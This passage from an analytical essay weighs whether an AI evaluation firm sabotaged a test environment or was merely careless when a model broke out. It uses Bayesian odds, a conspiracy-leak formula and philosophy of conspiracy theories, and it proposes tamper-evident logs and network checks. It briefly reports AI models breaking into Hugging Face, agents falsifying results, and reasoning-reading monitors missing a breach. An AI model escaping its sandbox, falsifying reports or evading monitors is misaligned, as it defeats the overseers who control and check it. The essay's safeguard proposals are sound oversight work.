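Bayes' rule can combine evidence of this kind. It starts with the odds of sabotage against another explanation before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under sabotage than under the other explanation. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of sabotage, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces them.

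The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at the details, the odds of deliberate sabotage rather than carelessness are 1 to 200. The real odds can't be estimated from the Mirai and Tiversa cases, but accidents in AI testing are plainly common.

| Evidence | Probability under sabotage | Probability under carelessness | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fault affects several clients | 80% | 40% | 2 |
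| Months pass without publicity | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| The founders have EA ties | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

The repeated fault is only slight evidence of sabotage, since a firm in a hurry also reuses environments. The long silence is evidence against sabotage. The ties add little evidence either way because they are common in the field.

The calculation is

1/200 × 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.003

The odds of sabotage against carelessness are now about 1 to 333, or a probability of 0.3% if those are the only possibilities. The evidence has slightly lowered the probability of sabotage, mostly because of the silence.

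| Change to the example | Odds of sabotage to carelessness | Probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 to 333 | 0.3% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 3,333 | 0.03% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 20 | 1 to 33 | 2.9% |
| The silence favours neither side (ratio 1) | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
| Only 10% of careless founders have EA ties (ratio 9) | 1 to 56 | 1.8% |
| The shared fault counted four times, by mistake (ratio 16) | 1 to 42 | 2.3% |
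| Starting odds of 1 to 20, neutral silence and rare ties together | 9 to 10 | 47% |

No single change in assumptions raises the probability of sabotage above 3%, but three together bring it close to even odds. Someone would have to think that sabotage is fairly common, that a patient saboteur would be willing to wait for a client to find the break-in, and that EA ties are unusual. That person's arithmetic could be correct, so the disagreement would be over the inputs. Researchers could measure one of them, the share of evaluation firms whose founders have such ties, fairly easily.

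The ratios are also not fully independent, though multiplying them assumes they are. A fault that stays hidden for months has more time to reach several clients, so the months of silence partly explain why it affected more than one. Counting the founders' EA ties as two pieces of evidence, such as a board seat and a donor who funds the same board, would create even more overlap.

The example omits permissive design, which should start with a higher probability than sabotage because it doesn't require anyone to plan a crime. If new evidence made an innocent mistake hard to believe, much of the probability lost by that explanation should go to permissive design.

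One internal record could outweigh all the evidence in the example. Suppose the configuration history showed that an engineer had removed a working block without recording a reason. If this would turn up in half of all sabotage cases but only 1% of careless ones, the ratio of 50 would raise the original probability from 0.3% to about 13%. If investigators then found a message from the same engineer hoping for a break-in, with a ratio of 100, the probability would reach about 94%. A record showing that the setting came from an older template, built for a test that needed the internet, might instead have a ratio of 0.1, which would lower the original 0.3% to 0.03%.

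### Making future claims checkable

Future incidents would be easier to investigate if an outside custodian kept a copy of the evaluator's logs. The evaluator's systems could send the custodian each network and administrator record as they create it. The software could also attach a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. Altering an old entry would change its code and every later one, so they would no longer match the custodian's copy. The logs could stay confidential unless an incident happened.

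The custodian should have no stake in the result. A developer has a reputation to protect. METR is a candidate, but it reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. An accuser would point out that an incident investigator benefits when incidents occur. A body that only stores records would attract less suspicion.

The evaluator and the client should also sign a specification that states whether the test has internet access and which systems the model may attack. Irregular has promised clearer documentation and wants to recheck evaluations before each run. To enforce the specification, a short automated test could try to contact an outside address from the test environment before the model starts, and stop the run if it connected when it shouldn't. This check would have caught the open connection in January. Later changes to the internet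 setting could require approval from two people, so a lone saboteur would need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague.

Monitoring should cover network traffic as well as what the model writes. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. An alarm triggered by any traffic leaving a sealed environment would not be affected by the model's reasoning.

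According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations in depth. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" drove the model's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. These questions don't cover the motives of the evaluator's staff. To test a sabotage claim, investigators would also need the evaluator's change history and interviews with the people who built the test, preferably under oath.

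Reporting deadlines would address suspicions about timing. The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies to notify people affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, though it describes this in one place as a call and in another as an obligation. A rule could go further and require an evaluator to tell the affected party and a government office within, say, 72 hours of discovering a break-in, with a public notice 30 days later. An evaluator that met these deadlines couldn't hold back a discovery until just before a vote. If it missed them, it would have to say when it first learned of the break-in, and the custodian's copy of the logs would help to check its answer.

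## Whether the motive is implausible and the claim unfalsifiable

Some critics reject the accusation without waiting for logs. They argue that no AI company would want such an incident, or that people who believe one was staged would explain away any evidence in the logs. Both arguments have some merit. But the critics who argue from motive were mostly defending OpenAI and other developers, and their points apply less well to an outside evaluator.

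### Replies to the marketing-stunt theory

Sam Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI paused training after the breach. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander reasons from this that the company "wouldn't invent an incident that would make them pause training". He says he would "eat crow" if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its chips anyway and had passed the interruption off as a safety measure.

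This argument's strength depends on how expensive the pause was, and Altman hadn't made clear whether it covered one model or all of them. Alexander also assumes that a company planning a stunt would have foreseen the cost. The company might have expected a week of alarmed but flattering publicity and then come under pressure to stop training.

Applied to an evaluator, the argument can even make the motive more plausible. An evaluation firm doesn't lose a product launch when its client stops training, and an employee who wanted AI development slowed would count the pause as a success. The firm could lose work, but that may not deter someone who cares mainly about regulation.

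The technology journalist Casey Newton calls the stunt theory "ridiculous" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He points out that OpenAI took days to notice the attack and that law enforcement got involved. Newton compares people who say "follow the money" to climate deniers who claim scientists are in it for the money. He discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

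The comparison with climate science fits the question of whether the breach happened, since Hugging Face detected it independently, but fits less well the question of why it happened. Climate researchers can check one another's data, but OpenAI holds most of the records of its own conduct, and Irregular holds most of the records about the open connection. Doubting a company's account of its own motives is more reasonable than doubting measurements that many separate groups have repeated.

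Newton also considers a "slightly stronger version" of the theory, in which OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. He doubts that any benefit would outweigh the risk of a model that nobody can control. This is a good argument against the claim that OpenAI caused the failure, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI took advantage of the failure afterwards. By then the company had already suffered the damage, and describing it in a flattering way had little downside.

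Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that if AI companies were promoting fear as marketing or to capture their regulators, they wouldn't restrain the employees who feel it most, and those employees wouldn't keep resigning in order to talk. Palisade Research had released interviews with current and former employees about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz says such interviews tend to come from former employees because current ones face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic.

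But a company can want to alarm people and still want to control who does it. A co-founder's essay about a powerful and frightening technology may help to sell it, while an engineer's complaint that his employers are gambling with people's lives probably won't. The restraint was also incomplete, since the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Alexander reports that both companies' official accounts appeared to endorse the letter. Mowshowitz's argument therefore counts against a constant campaign of fear, but much less against executives raising alarm at times they choose.

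It offers evaluators little defence, because they talk openly about the danger. The same post by Mowshowitz describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents, where METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn testified. People who can put their case to senators have less need to commit a secret crime to get attention, though the hearing might not have happened without the breach.

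Mowshowitz also noticed that nobody in the companies or the safety community had objected to the FTC's investigation. People hiding a plot would have good reason to fear subpoenas, so the lack of objections is evidence against a broad plot, but only slight evidence, because objecting would have looked terrible.

Motives are also easy to find after the event. Alexander points out that Hugging Face, the victim, had its own story to promote. Its business benefits when open models do well, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million from OpenAI to help build defences. Delangue also reposted commentary that credited an open Chinese model with a "heroic stand" against the attack, although the model had only analysed the attack after it succeeded. Alexander accuses the company only of spin, but anyone determined to include it in a conspiracy could build a motive from these facts.

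### Whether somebody would have talked

People often reject a conspiracy theory because too many people would have had to keep the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this objection into a formula. Suppose N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance L that it comes out within t years is

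L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated φ as the expected number of leaks a year and assumed that one leak is enough to expose the plot. He estimated p from three real secrets that came out. His lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users. He assumed that all 30,000 agency staff had known about it for six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. His highest estimate, 245 in a million, comes from bad forensic work at the FBI, which he assumed 500 people had known about for six years.

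The table applies his lowest and highest estimates to plots of three sizes: 5,000 people (an invented figure for a plot across the AI safety movement), 50 (roughly everyone at Irregular) and 3 (a few insiders).

| People who know | Chance of exposure within 1 year | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% to 51% | 18% to 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.02% to 1.2% | 0.2% to 11% |
| 3 | 0.001% to 0.07% | 0.01% to 0.7% |

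Three insiders could expect to keep their secret for a decade even at the higher rate, so the lack of a leak is almost no evidence against a plot that small. A movement-wide plot would be much harder to hide for long, but less than a year has passed since the January break-in. At the lower rate, 5,000 people would have a 98% chance of staying undetected for a year. At the higher rate, a year of silence would roughly halve the odds of such a plot, and silence until 2036 would lower them much further.

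The formula has had its own troubles. Three days after publication, a reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, found an error in how Grimes treated groups that shrink as their members die. His curves for these groups showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with a running total of the changing leak rate:

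L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

If the number of people stays the same, the integral equals tφ, so the correction doesn't affect the table.

Another reader objected that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one rate was more than 50 times the other two. The paper's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest in his analysis. This defends the paper's conclusions about plots involving hundreds of thousands of people, but it is less useful for an AI company, whose leak rate could be anywhere in that range or outside it. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which raises his rates, but he also counted many people who probably knew nothing, which lowers them. He thinks the second error is probably larger.

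Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula also puts an odd ceiling of 63% on the chance of exposure in the first year, even with a million conspirators. If each person's silence were independent of everyone else's, the 5,000 people in the table would have a 71% chance of exposure in that year at the higher rate, rather than the formula's 51%.

None of this applies to an engineer who acted alone and told nobody, because he has no accomplice who could talk. His act also doesn't fit the usual definition of a conspiracy. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as one that explains an event by the secret actions of a small group, and notes that a person acting alone is not a conspiracy.

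### Popper, Keeley and the spread of distrust

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. A theory fails this test if its believers can fit every possible result into it, and critics often accuse conspiracy theorists of doing this. For example, someone who is sure that Irregular staged its break-ins can explain an innocent log by saying that the saboteur planned for an inspection, and a lack of incriminating messages by saying that he deleted them.

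Keeley doesn't think unfalsifiability is the main fault of conspiracy theories. Neutrinos are hard to detect, but conspirators actively try to avoid detection, so we should expect some evidence to be missing or misleading if a conspiracy is real. Richard Nixon obstructed the investigation of Watergate, and an investigator who insisted on falsifiability from the start might have dropped the case too soon.

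Keeley worries about how far the distrust has to spread. His main example is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. According to one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms knew about the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. At first the theory implicated only a few agents and their superiors. But the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers had to add the FBI to the cover-up, and then the journalists who, by their account, must have found out and kept quiet. The theory becomes less believable with each addition.

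The believer also loses sources of information. Most of what people know comes from reports they trust, whether from a laboratory, a newspaper or a government office. Someone who has to distrust all of these will eventually have no good reason to believe anything, including the facts that first made the official story look suspicious.

Keeley also warns against making too much of unexplained details. Early news reports suggested that the bureau had received a warning of the bombing, and nobody ever explained them. But he argues that even a true theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of it is false. In the Irregular case, the company's reference to "a single evaluation scenario" doesn't fit Anthropic's account of several, but it could easily be a defensive company's poor choice of words.

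Probability theory can separate reasonable suspicion from the kind that no evidence can touch. Suppose an accuser thinks there is a 10% chance of sabotage before METR reports on Anthropic's incidents, and an 80% chance that METR will find nothing suspicious. His estimates after the two possible reports, weighted by how likely each report is, must average out to the 10% he started with. If a clean report would raise his estimate to 12%, a damning one would have to lower it to 2%:

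0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%

If the accuser would think sabotage more likely after METR found evidence of it, he must think it less likely after METR looks and finds none. The change may be small if he thinks METR would probably miss the evidence, but he can't reasonably treat the lack of findings as further proof of the plot.

### When readers discount the investigators

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach has already met this sort of distrust. The Stanford Review describes the careers of the three people who wrote it. Hjalmar Wijk had worked at two EA research groups, Ajeya Cotra at Coefficient Giving, and Ryan Greenblatt with 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving funds. The newspaper presents the report as a step in the campaign that "laid the groundwork" for what followed, but doesn't dispute the report's findings.

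It is fair to ask about such ties, because a reviewer who wants AI slowed may make an incident sound more alarming than it was, or go easy on friends. Readers can give more weight to findings that others can check. But a tie doesn't prove that a finding is wrong, so a sceptic still has to identify the mistaken finding.

Some of what the two groups said also fits poorly with a campaign to cause alarm. Wijk and his colleagues described the agents' falsifications as small. Redwood's founder, Buck Shlegeris, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, had warned his allies who worry about AI not to overclaim about the breach. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any training to behave well, in which case the breach couldn't show that such training fails.

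An accuser could reply that Shlegeris was only protecting the campaign's credibility. That may be true, but this reasoning treats both alarm and restraint from Redwood's staff as evidence of a plot, so nothing they could say would be evidence against it.

Discounting METR and Redwood wouldn't be enough to support a staging theory. The accuser would also have to distrust Hugging Face's account of how it found the intrusion and, if FTC investigators later found only carelessness, the FTC as well. The Stanford Review has alleged only exploitation, not staging.

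The carelessness explanation is even harder to dismiss as the work of friendly investigators in the Irregular incidents, because Effort, which is openly hostile to effective altruism, gives much the same explanation. An accuser who still suspects sabotage could guard against endless distrust by saying now whose findings he would accept and what they would have to show.

### Judging each claim separately

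Several philosophers think critics are too quick to dismiss conspiracy theories as a class. Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, roughly the idea that whatever happens in society happens because powerful people planned it. Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees that this idea is false but says that "no sane person maintains" it. There could be any number of real conspiracies even if the idea is false. Popper would arguably have agreed, since he was criticizing social scientists who look only for people's intentions.

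Pigden adds that many cock-ups are conspiracies that failed. Evidence that a test went badly wrong therefore can't by itself show that nobody planned the incident. In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited*, he calls a general policy of not believing conspiracy theories "a political disaster". Citizens who followed it in the 1970s would have had to ignore the evidence about Watergate.

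Particularists think each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own evidence, while generalists think something is wrong with conspiracy theories as such. In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, M R. X. Dentith argues that particularists can accept many of the generalists' worries, because those worries only ever apply to some conspiracy theories.

Not everyone accepts this. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularism conflicts even with this moderate view. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, argues for being suspicious of conspiracy theories in general. He considers a theory unfounded once its supporters can save it only by supposing that the conspirators are superhumanly intelligent and powerful.

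Boudry's test would count strongly against a theory in which effective altruists controlled the evaluators, the press and the FTC, but not against the claim that one engineer changed a network setting and lied about it, because that takes no special intelligence or power. Even someone as suspicious of conspiracy theories as Boudry would have to check the configuration records before rejecting that claim.

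In M. Giulia Napolitano's view, whether a belief counts as a conspiracy theory depends on how the person holds it rather than on what the theory says. Suppose two people made the same accusation against Irregular. If one treated it as a guess to check and the other stayed certain of it whatever the records showed, only the second would be a conspiracy theorist.

Alexander, for example, judges the claims about *Pacing the Frontier* separately. He rejects the idea that OpenAI invented the breach, but gives about a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter and used nonprofits as figureheads, so that it would look more like a grassroots effort and less like an antitrust problem. He expects that a behind-the-scenes book in ten years may settle the question. If the theory is true, the hidden organisers were developers, so it wouldn't support the accusation against evaluators.

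### Which versions evidence could refute

The sabotage claim is falsifiable if the accuser is willing to accept evidence against it. If the configuration history showed that the open connection had an innocent origin, and the client's documents matched, a reasonable accuser should drop the claim or nearly drop it. Documents could also count against the negligence claim and much of the exploitation claim.

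The permissive-design claim is harder to disprove because accusers can weaken it whenever the evidence goes against them. If investigators find no sign that anyone knowingly chose a permissive setup, accusers can say that nobody chose it and the engineers just didn't mind what happened.

In its weakest form, the accusation is only that someone secretly wanted an incident. Suppose an engineer hoped for a striking incident but did his job exactly as he would have without that hope. His logs and messages would be the same either way. Every piece of evidence would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no investigation could make the accusation more or less probable. His hope also wouldn't explain the incident, because it didn't affect what he did.

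Unconscious bias is different because it could affect people's work even if they honestly denied it. An experiment might reveal it, though a single incident can't. Researchers could give many test designers the same specification, tell a random half that an impressive result would be published, and see whether that half left more connections open. The Gujarat trial exposed biased pollution audits in a similar way, without relying on confessions. A positive result would show that evaluators tend towards looser setups when they expect publicity, but not that this tendency caused the January break-in.

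### Accusers with interests of their own

Asking who benefits is a legitimate part of judging a conspiracy claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists it among the criteria for deciding whether to believe one, along with whether the theory has internal faults and how well it explains the evidence. The question also applies to the accusers. David Sacks is a venture capitalist and Brian Chau has campaigned against restrictions on AI, so each had reasons to want people to believe him.

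Some groups on the accusers' side of the debate also work in secret. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, describes a campaign for Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to the industry's political fund Leading the Future. A marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, also connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", appeared to belong to such a person and posted violent imagery.

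If Lorenz and Johnston are right about the second account, somebody connected with an industry group was making safety advocates look dangerous by impersonating one. This is a much smaller deception than staging a break-in, but it is another reason not to dismiss the possibility of hidden provocation in AI politics. It also means that the suspicion has to extend to industry groups as well as safety advocates.

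Nothing in Obsolete's account connects either group to the articles about Irregular or to Sacks and Chau. Even if a lobbyist had paid for one of those articles, Irregular's test environment would still have had the open connection that Effort described.
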